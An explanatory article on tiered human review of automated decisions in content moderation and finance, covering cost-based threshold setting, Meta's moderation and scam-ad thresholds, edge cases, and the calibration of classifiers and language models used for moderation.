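# Tiered Human Review of Automated Decisions in Content Moderation and Finance

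## How tiered review works

Tiered review divides a large number of decisions between software and people. The software scores every case and settles most of them alone. It sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, who passes a few on to a specialist. People affected by a decision can usually appeal. Social media platforms use tiered review to decide which posts to remove, and banks, lenders and payment companies use it to decide which payments to block, which customers to investigate and which loans to grant. Software now makes most of the decisions on the platforms, as the Oversight Board observed in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

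### A post and a payment

Suppose someone posts a video of wounded people after an air strike, with a caption condemning the attack. A classifier, a program trained on past decisions to recognise content that breaks the rules, gives the video a score meant to express how likely it is to be a violation. The system automatically removes posts that score above an upper threshold and allows those that score below a lower one. Posts with scores in between, known as the review band, go to a person.

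TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes how the platform reviews videos. Automated systems check each upload before it appears. If they find nothing, the video goes live. If they find a possible violation, they remove the video when confidence is high and otherwise send it to a moderator. TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. The system may also send a video to moderators once it has drawn a lot of views, even if its score was low.

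Review queues can be ordered by priority instead of arrival time. According to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), Facebook's software removes posts that it rates as almost certain violations and ranks the rest by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. A mild post that few people see may therefore never reach a reviewer.

If the air-strike video does reach a first-line reviewer, the reviewer compares it with the written rules, which typically restrict gore but make allowances for people documenting a war. A reviewer who cannot settle the question escalates the case to someone with more expertise or authority. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) names subject experts on the company's operations and policy teams as the next tier. TikTok has specialist teams for misinformation, with direct access to outside fact-checkers.

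If the platform removes the video, its author can appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge such decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Out-of-court settlement bodies, a further step outside the company, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to contest.

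An appeal does not always reach a person. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes an Instagram user who posted a video in November 2023 of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta had lowered its threshold for removing graphic content after the attacks of 7 October, and its systems removed the video automatically. They also rejected the user's appeal automatically, because the classifiers indicated high confidence in a violation. The case reached the Board, the top tier of review, without any human review in between. Meta restored the post, behind a warning screen, only after the Board selected the case.

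Suppose a bank customer uses her card at an online shop for the first time. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes how one large payment processor handles this. Its fraud model gives the payment a score from 0 to 99 in real time. By default, a score of 65 or above (the lower threshold) means elevated risk, and 75 or above (the upper threshold) means high risk. A payment scored 23 goes through, one scored 92 is blocked, and one scored 68 goes through but also enters a review queue if the shop's plan includes one. These thresholds are only starting values. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* marks the fixed high-risk block as deprecated and offers controls with thresholds that can change.

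Here the first-line reviewer works for the shop. If the customer's bank had flagged the payment with its own model, the reviewer would be a bank analyst, who might call the customer and could escalate to a fraud investigator if the account looked hijacked. The customer appeals by complaining, which is less formal than appealing on a platform. A shop that knows a blocked payment was legitimate can put the customer on an allow list, which prevents future blocks but does not retry the blocked payment.

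### Before the decision takes effect, or after

TikTok's moderators can review a flagged video before it appears, and it goes live only if they find no violation. At Stripe, payments in the review queue are typically already complete, and the reviewer can approve, refund, or refund and report fraud, according to Stripe's *Review payments*. A shop that wants to review a payment before taking the money can reserve it on the card. If the reviewer then cancels the payment, the reserved money is released and no refund is needed, according to Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments*.

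Review beforehand makes honest people wait. Review afterwards lets the harm happen first, so it suits decisions that someone can reverse. A refund undoes most of the damage of a fraudulent card payment, whereas a news video restored after a week has lost most of its audience. (Meta's cross-check programme changes the default for selected accounts, leaving their flagged posts up while people review them.)

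Later review is also easier to skip, because the system has already acted and nothing appears to be waiting for the review. In a case about news reporting on the Taliban, the Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed a post and restricted the poster's account. A second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The post then entered a queue meant to catch wrongful removals. That queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers at the time, and none of them looked at the post.

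### Recommendations in finance

Financial software often recommends a decision, whereas platform software acts on its own. For a loan application, it recommends approving, declining, or referring the application to an underwriter, the employee who assesses credit risk by hand. In monitoring for fraud and money laundering, it recommends raising an alert, which is a case flagged for human investigation, or closing one. In investment, it recommends a product or portfolio to a client or the client's adviser.

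Of these uses, lending fits the two-threshold picture closely. Money-laundering monitoring often has only a lower threshold, because even a case with a very high score goes to an investigator instead of triggering an automatic penalty. Investment suggestions fit worst, because it may take years to tell whether one was bad. If staff accept nearly everything the software recommends, its recommendations differ little from decisions.

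### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless case treated as harmful, such as a lawful post removed or an honest payment blocked. A false negative is a harmful case treated as harmless. Banks generally also count an alert on an innocent customer as a false positive, even when it only takes up an investigator's afternoon.

How many of each a system produces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are actually harmful. This rate is tiny on platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an estimate based on views. The table uses invented counts for 100,000 posts with a base rate of 0.2%.

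| Where the score falls | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold (removed) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In the review band (sent to a person) | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Below the lower threshold (let through) | 40 | 99,460 | 99,500 |
| All posts | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that really were violations. For the automatic removals, it is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system catches. The automatic removals catch 90 out of 200, or 45%. If reviewers then judge all 400 posts in the band correctly, recall rises to 160 out of 200, or 80%, and precision to 160 out of 170, about 94%. Reviewing the band is a good use of their time because roughly one post in six there is a violation, compared with about one in 2,500 below the lower threshold.

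Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. If the firm had no reviewers and left up every post in the band, it would make 120 mistakes in 100,000 decisions and be 99.88% accurate. A system that removed nothing would still be 99.80% accurate.

Platforms publish figures with this pattern. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected what the eight largest platforms in the EU reported about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which would mean that its automation missed nearly half the violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 on user content and a recall of 0.0015. However, they found inconsistent or incomplete data from every platform, so YouTube's low recall may be due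 as much to an odd way of counting as to a weak classifier.

Precision is easier to check than recall. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. Measuring recall requires finding the violations that got through. With the table's figures, a random sample of 10,000 posts from below the lower threshold would contain about four violations.

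Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Stripe tells businesses that issue cards that blocking more transactions generally lets less fraud through but makes more legitimate payments fail. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

### Why people cannot review everything

Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) notes that even at 99% accuracy, the company would make a million mistakes a day.

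The 99% was hypothetical, and newer measurements of removals are lower. In the third quarter of 2025, users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta removed less than 1% of it, and less than 0.1% of it by mistake. For every hundred billion pieces produced in the quarter, that means fewer than about 1.1 million wrongful removals a day. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures cover both human and automated decisions. Software faults can also change them quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

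Other platforms work at a similar scale. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Automated systems took down 178 million of them, and TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630 million records of moderation decisions with the EU's public database in six months, or about 3.4 million a day.

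Meta (2022) counted over 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies. Users post billions of items a day, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) says reviewers cannot possibly get through them all. By a rough estimate, 15,000 people sharing just one billion posts would each have to judge more than two every second for an eight-hour shift. Even if they looked only at the 100 million daily enforcement attempts, they would have about four seconds for each. Meta's plan to give more of the work to large language models would change who does the reviewing, but it would not let people see everything. Payment decisions must also be fast, since a shopper at a checkout expects an answer within seconds.

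### The argument and its six assumptions

People can review only a small fraction of the cases, so the argument for tiered review is that a firm should spend their time where human review is most likely to improve the outcome and leave the rest to software. This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on six assumptions.

1. Firms can state the costs of error well enough to place the thresholds. Someone has to say how many lawful posts are worth losing to stop one harmful one, or how many honest shoppers a firm may turn away per fraud prevented.

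2. The score separates hard cases from easy ones. A case that the model gets wrong with great confidence never enters the review band, and the Al-Shifa video shows that it may stay out even on appeal.

3. Firms can recognise beforehand the decisions with most at stake. A score expresses how likely harm is, and says little about how much hangs on the answer. For that a firm needs other signs, such as the size of a payment or the number of people watching a video.

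4. Reviewers reach a case while it still matters. The post about the Taliban was in the right queue, and that did it no good.

5. Reviewers judge independently of the machine, and better than it does. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) asserts that people tend to decide better where a case is ambiguous or full of nuance, but offers no figures. If reviewers mostly go along with the score, the review band adds expense and delay and corrects very little.

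6. Errors in the cases nobody reviews come to light. In the table, the ten harmless posts that the system removed have authors who may complain. The 40 violations that it let through may have nobody who knows to report them, and unless the firm goes looking, they will appear in its records as correct decisions.

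## Where the thresholds should lie

A firm that can estimate what each kind of mistake costs can calculate its thresholds with a little algebra. The calculation also shows which costs the firm must know precisely and which it needs only roughly.

### From costs to thresholds

Suppose a post has probability *p* of being a violation. Let *a* be the loss from removing a harmless post, *b* the loss from leaving a violation up, and *r* the cost of one human review. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss from removal is (1 − *p*)*a*. The expected loss from leaving it up is *pb*. Sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs *r*, whether or not the post is a violation.

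The firm should choose the cheapest option, so it should send a post to a reviewer when *r* is less than both (1 − *p*)*a* and *pb*. Solving for *p* gives a lower threshold of *r*/*b* and an upper threshold of 1 − *r*/*a*.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong removal, 4 for a missed violation and 0.1 for a review, in any unit. If *p* is the probability that a post is a violation, a firm with no reviewers should remove the post whenever 1 − *p* is less than 4*p*, which means whenever *p* is above 0.2. About four in five posts just above this threshold are harmless, but removing them is still justified because a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong removal. With perfect reviewers, the firm should send posts with *p* between 0.025 and 0.9 to review and automatically remove only those above 0.9.

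In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals for classifiers that can decline to decide, and researchers still call the result Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes, with a loss of 1 for either error and *c* for declining. The classifier treats a case as positive if the probability that it is positive is above 1 − *c*, treats it as negative if that probability is below *c*, and declines in between. This is the rule above with *a* and *b* both equal to 1. If *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so scores can be rough except near the thresholds.

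Chow's two-class rule treats both errors as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) addresses errors that are not equally bad, with no option to withhold a decision. If correct decisions carry no penalty, the best single threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which gives the 0.2. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a large payment can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate, so the best threshold depends on the amount at stake.

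Elkan's cut depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A platform doesn't need to assign an absolute value to removing a lawful post or missing a threat, as long as it can say how many of one error it would accept to avoid one of the other. If reviewers are perfect, it doesn't need even that comparison, because the upper threshold depends only on *a* and *r*, and the lower one only on *b* and *r*. Doubling *b* to 8 halves the lower threshold to 0.0125 and leaves the upper one at 0.9. Managers who can't agree on how removing a witness's post compares with missing a threat might still agree that preventing either error is worth a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

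### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, so each threshold again depends on the costs of both kinds of error. If reviewers misjudge 10% of both harmless and harmful posts, the expected cost of a review is *r* + 0.1[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*], which is 0.2 + 0.3*p* in the example. The review band then shrinks to values of *p* between about 0.054 and 0.615.

For example, automatically removing a post with a score of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3. Sending it to a reviewer has an expected loss of 0.41: 0.1 for the reviewer's time, 0.03 for the chance of removing a harmless post, and 0.28 for the chance of clearing a violation. The reviewer is right 90% of the time and automatic removal only 70%, but the reviewer's mistakes do more damage on average because most posts at this score are violations, and clearing a violation is worse than removing a harmless post.

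| Share of posts that reviewers misjudge | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.615 |
| 20% | 0.088 | 0.438 |
| 30% | 0.129 | 0.316 |

A review provides information, and when that information is less reliable, fewer cases justify a review. As reviewers become less accurate, review stays worthwhile longest for posts with scores around 0.2, where the score gives the least indication of what to do. Once reviewers misjudge about 44% of posts, which is close to chance, no post is worth sending to them.

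Under this rule, a firm with careless reviewers should automate more and remove posts that it is only 62% sure about, which is an uncomfortable result. But the rule also shows how much better reviewing is worth. At a score of 0.2, a review by someone who errs 10% of the time costs 0.26 in total, compared with 0.1 for a perfect one. The firm could more than double its spending on such a review and still lower its total cost if that eliminated the errors, which is a decent argument for a specialist tier.

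The even 10% is a simplification. Reviewers who know that a miss counts four times as much can lean towards removal when in doubt, and the band would then shrink less. They may also err more on the ambiguous posts in the band.

### Who pays for which mistake

Cost-based methods rely on information that is usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that designing a cost function for each problem may not be feasible. Chow's rule also needs true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off.

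Costs are easy to get wrong even when only money is at stake. Elkan discusses a dataset of German loan applicants with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's money where it was, whether or not she would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must cost the same. The 1 is a profit that the bank failed to make, and it belongs in the table as a gain from lending. With either table, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six, so this mistake does not change the threshold. A bank that counted the profit twice, as a loss when it refuses and a gain when it lends, would raise the threshold to two in seven and lend to riskier people. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from the same starting point, the bank's position before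 it decides.

A bank has figures to put in the table. In Elkan's card example, the bank is liable for fraud, so it loses the amount of any fraudulent payment it approves. Platforms have no comparable figures for speech. The harm from a missed threat falls on the person threatened, and the harm from a wrongful removal falls on the author and on people who wanted to see the post. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which, it concluded, Meta had suppressed content, largely in support of Palestinians. It cautioned that the cases were not necessarily representative, so they show who was harmed but give little indication of how often.

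A firm that bears only part of a cost will set different thresholds from those the public would want. Suppose the costs in the worked example are the true ones, but the firm bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed violation, so its *b* is 0.4. Its upper threshold stays at 0.9. With perfect reviewers, its lower threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.25, so posts with up to a one-in-four chance of being violations go through without review. Without reviewers, its single threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.71.

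Thresholds can reasonably differ within one platform. The harm from missing a violation depends on the subject and the audience. An insult, for example, does less harm than an image of child abuse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company actively looks for illegal and high-severity content but mostly waits for a user's report before acting on milder violations. For teenagers, Meta still hides bullying without waiting for a report. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on what the system does to people. Disabling an account is drastic, and according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against it.

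Thresholds also differ by country because laws do. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted over 84 million items of gambling content in Indonesia, where the law requires it to restrict such content automatically. The state has decided how serious a missed item is, so the company's own estimate hardly matters.

### Comments from the Palestinian territories, October 2023

Meta has seldom disclosed a threshold as a number, but the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023) reported one set. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and managers tightened the filters that hide them. Many still got through. A Meta manager singled out the Palestinian territories as a particular source, and the company tightened the filters a second time for that area alone.

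A letter from US Senator Warren's office to Meta's chief executive repeats the Journal's figures. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was 80% certain of a violation. It lowered that threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. The threshold depended on where users were, not on the language they wrote in.

Elkan's formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what relative weight on the two kinds of error would justify a given threshold. If the only choice is to hide a comment or show it, an 80% threshold makes sense for a firm that considers a wrongly hidden comment four times as bad as a missed one. At 40%, a wrongly hidden comment is two-thirds as bad as a miss, and at 25% it is one-third as bad. On this reading, Meta's move from 80% to 25% for one group of users made misses twelve times as important, relative to wrongful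 hiding, within a couple of weeks.

Hiding a comment is milder than removing it, which is a reason for a lower threshold. The Intercept (2023) reported that users found their comments had moved to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. Many of these comments contained a Palestinian flag. Meta confirmed that it was hiding comments with the flag emoji in certain "offensive" contexts that broke its rules.

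Meta may also not have changed its view of the costs. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's story, mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, apparently meaning violent ones. Elkan proved that when violations become more common and nothing else changes, the odds that a given comment is a violation rise by the same factor as the odds for comments in general. If those general odds rose sixfold, a comment that the old model scored at 40% would really have an 80% chance of being a violation. If they rose twelvefold, the same would be true of a comment scored at 25%. So the first reduction, and possibly most of the second, could have been a correction for a higher share of violations.

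That defence is flawed because Elkan's result assumes that harmless comments look the way they did before. In a war they don't, because frightened and grieving people start posting flags and prayers in large numbers. The Journal also found that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic.

Meta gave a different explanation. According to Ynetnews, a spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, and that the company had to lower the threshold to match its results in other regions. The cost-based rule doesn't support this aim. If scores are accurate and each kind of error does the same harm in two places, the thresholds should be the same, even though more violations will be missed in the place that has more of them. Equal results require a lower threshold there, which makes a harmless comment from that place more likely to disappear. Meta could have argued that hateful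 comments were more dangerous in a war zone, which would have been a claim about costs that others could challenge. Some of its employees objected, citing its public pledge to apply its policies equally around the world.

Meta was more explicit about its weights when it lowered the threshold for graphic content, the change that preceded the Al-Shifa removal. It told the Oversight Board that the change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages and put safety first. For some automatic removals it also withheld the strikes that normally count against an account, which makes a wrong removal less harmful and so gives some support to a lower threshold. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary measures. But it objected to erring on the side of removal for videos that document possible war crimes, partly because such removals can deprive people on the ground of information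 they need to stay safe, whereas Meta had treated safety only as a reason to remove content. Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023.

### More confidence before removal, January 2025

In January 2025 Meta, by contrast, moved toward removing less content automatically. It had estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to its first-quarter report, Meta switched off automated systems that erred too often, gave others more signals, raised the thresholds for automatic removal, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing anything. By the rule above, a higher upper threshold makes sense if the company now considers wrong removals worse than it used to, or if review has become cheaper or better.

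Meta said that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the weekly reduction at more than 75%.

Part of this comes from removing less. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and those for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. A company that removes half as much with the same precision makes half as many wrong removals. Precision also seems to have improved, but not dramatically. The December estimate implies 80% to 90%, and Meta's first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. The December estimate left out large spam attacks, so the two are not strictly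 comparable.

After the change, Meta made 4 million fewer removals for hateful conduct in a quarter. If one or two in ten of those removals would have been mistakes, the change left up between 400,000 and 800,000 harmless posts and more than 3 million violating ones. That trade-off would be good only to someone who considers a wrong removal at least four times as bad as a missed violation. The true trade-off was probably better, because a higher threshold first stops removals in the least certain cases, which contain more mistakes than average. Meta also relaxed some of its rules on hateful conduct in the same month, so some of the posts were no longer violations.

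Raising a removal threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, is right if removing the posts that score in that range does more harm than leaving them up. The share of those posts that are harmless would settle the question. Meta publishes only the precision of all removals together, which is weak evidence about the posts in that range.

Meta also publishes prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. For most types of violation, prevalence barely changed in early 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta said its work to reduce mistakes was one of the causes. It rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to "changes we made to reduce mistakes", and the company then took steps to lower it. These are small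 shares of a very large number of views. Later figures are higher, but in the third quarter of 2025 Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples, so comparing them with the earlier figures would be misleading.

The average can also hide what happens to particular people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared abuse of US politicians before and after the change. It found that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta answered, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both statements can be true, because thirty thousand comments barely affect a platform-wide average, even though the people they target see many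 of them. The size of the increase is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of greater political anger that year.

### Banning advertisers for fraud

In November 2025 Reuters described a third threshold, based on internal Meta documents (the investigation is reproduced in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Below that level, advertisers that Meta still considered likely scammers had to bid more to win ad auctions.

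The 95% threshold drew most of the attention, but it may be the most defensible part. In the worked example, the upper threshold is 0.9 even though a miss is four times as bad as a wrong removal, because perfect reviewers handle everything just below it. If banning and doing nothing were the only options, however, a 95% threshold would imply that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, which is hard to believe when the victims can lose their savings. Whether 95% is justified therefore depends on what happens to an advertiser at 94%.

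By Reuters' account, Meta did too little. The higher ad prices made scams less profitable but also brought Meta more money from those that still ran. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the prices had some effect. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some large advertisers collected more than 500 without being blocked.

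More scams got through because of how Meta defined a violation. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, such as advertisements for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Even a perfectly accurate score for rule-breaking would have been low for most of these scams, so no threshold on that score would have helped.

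Meta's losses from errors also differ from the public's for scam advertisements in a way that they don't for speech, because Meta earns revenue from the scams it misses. One document put revenue from scam advertisements with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, while another put expected penalties at up to $1 billion. Elkan showed that a decision-maker who loses no more by missing a harmful case than by catching it does best never to act. But Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, so it must have counted other losses, such as the trust of users and honest advertisers.

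According to a February 2025 document, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. The limit included revenue lost by blocking real scams as well as by blocking honest advertisers by mistake, so correct bans also used up the allowance.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He also disputed a document's statement that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Another document described a plan to concentrate on countries where the company feared regulators would act soon. If Meta followed that plan, its enforcement in each country depended on the fines it expected there, and people in countries with weak regulators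 got less protection from the same scam.

Governments can change this by making the company pay for what it misses. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, alleging that Meta let them continue because of the revenue, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. In a separate case, Meta has argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, as MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports. Making Meta liable for its users' scam losses would go further, putting it in much the same position as the bank in Elkan's example, which pays for the fraud it fails to stop. Such rules in Europe and Britain could cost Meta as much as $9.3 billion, according to an internal analysis cited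 by Carrier Management (2025).

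## Edge cases and the limits of a confidence score

The cost formulas treat a score as the true probability of a violation. A person reviews a hard case only if its score falls in the review band, but many hard cases get extreme scores, partly because the term "edge case" covers four different kinds of case.

### Four kinds of edge case

Cases with nearly identical scores can be handled differently if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the upper threshold is 0.9, the system sends a post scored 0.88 to a reviewer but automatically removes one scored 0.91. Because the review band is defined by score, the cases in it need not be hard for a person, who may see at once that "attack" in a post refers to a chess opening.

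A case may be unlike the data the model learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. Automated tools perform worse on such material, and Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, cites this as a technical reason for keeping people involved. A classifier scores every post, including posts in slang absent from its training data, and those scores fall in the middle review band only by chance. For posts that mix languages, *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) proposes a separate check, which runs the system on both the post and a plain English version and sends the post to a person if the two decisions differ.

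Competent people often disagree about cases such as satire and reclaimed slurs. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that people had already rated. The model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to a comment sarcastically thanking someone for demonstrating the lack of a functioning brain, but only 59% of the raters called it toxic. Across the whole set, the model's confidence predicted which comments divided people no better than chance, so a review band based on it would miss many of those comments.

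Finally, a case may depend on context that the model cannot see or cannot use. The Oversight Board describes an Instagram picture about the symptoms of breast cancer, which a nudity classifier removed even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its systems detect such signals, and in 30 days in early 2023 the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the systems would previously have removed. Missing context also lets harmful posts through. A Polish post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a text about curtains that hang themselves, and Meta's systems missed the call to suicide. Missing context does not lower a model's confidence score, so few of these cases fall within the review band.

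### A speech in Pakistan's parliament

In May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. He said conditions would not improve until 50 generals and as many politicians, judges and bureaucrats were hanged, according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The caption repeated the line. People shared the post about 20,000 times.

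The Oversight Board's 2024 decision *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* traces one post through the tiers of review. Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as a possible violation. First-line reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. One found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet that posted it belonged to Meta's cross-check programme, so the post stayed up pending another review. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that it broke no rule, and the Board agreed.

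The experts relied on facts about the speaker, the outlet and the country. The politician had included himself among those to be hanged, named no one in particular and compared the hangings to a mythical Egyptian sacrifice to stop the Nile from flooding. Specialists told the Board that Pakistani politicians often talk this way. The outlet was reporting the speech without endorsing it, and Meta's rules made an exception for such reporting.

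Forty-five flags from the same systems on the same post are weak evidence. A second reviewer adds more evidence, but the reviewers' disagreement doesn't mean the question had no good answer. The Board thought the post was clearly within the rules, though it accepted that figurative threats are hard to tell from real ones at scale. More time and local knowledge settled the question, which is the best argument for a specialist tier. But the post reached that tier partly because of who had published it. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, the second reviewer's decision would probably have led to its removal.

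### Calibration, and cases that skip review

A model is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the posts it scores 0.8 are violations. An overconfident model gives scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a firm uses the thresholds of 0.025 and 0.9 from the earlier example with perfect reviewers, and has 1,000 posts in four groups. The overconfident model in the table squares the true odds. A post with an 80% chance of being a violation has odds of 4 to 1, which the model squares to 16 to 1, giving a score of 0.94.

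| Posts | Share that are violations | Calibrated score | Result | Overconfident score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97% | 0.97 | Removed | 0.999 | Removed |
| 300 | 80% | 0.80 | Reviewed | 0.94 | Removed |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | Reviewed | 0.50 | Reviewed |
| 400 | 10% | 0.10 | Reviewed | 0.01 | Let through |

The calibrated model sends 800 posts to reviewers, removes 6 harmless posts and lets no violations through. The overconfident model sends only 100 posts to reviewers, but it removes 66 harmless posts and lets 40 violations through. With the earlier weights (1 for a wrong removal, 4 for a missed violation and 0.1 for a review), the total loss rises from 86 to 236, although someone watching only the review queue would just see a lighter workload.

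The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Here the right constant is 2, because halving the logarithm undoes the squaring. The firm could instead keep the scores and move the upper threshold to 0.988 and the lower one to 0.0007, with the same effect. Either way, it needs a sample of posts with known answers to measure how far off the scores are.

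Neither repair changes the order of the scores. If the model ranks a harmless news report above most real threats, the report will still be near the top after scaling. Even the calibrated model removes six harmless posts in the first row, and their scores don't distinguish them from the 194 violations around them. Calibration describes groups of cases, so even a perfectly calibrated model can assign high confidence to a wrong decision in a particular case.

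### How well language models know when they are wrong

Language models tend to be overconfident. In a preregistered study of a range of tasks, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 moderation items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. The best temperature constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so even the mildest case was worse than the one in the table. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

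Hu then measured how the error rate would change if people took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, because many of that model's mistakes were confident ones. OLMo also had one of the two lowest calibration errors of the six models, so calibration error alone is a poor guide to whether review will help.

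These were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much less capable than the best current models. Yadav asked 14 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to state the probability that each of 56 comments was toxic, and found calibration errors between 0.05 and 0.19. These errors are smaller, but 56 comments are too few to rank the models. A temperature fitted on a benchmark where half the items are harmful would also be wrong for a platform where one post in 500 is harmful.

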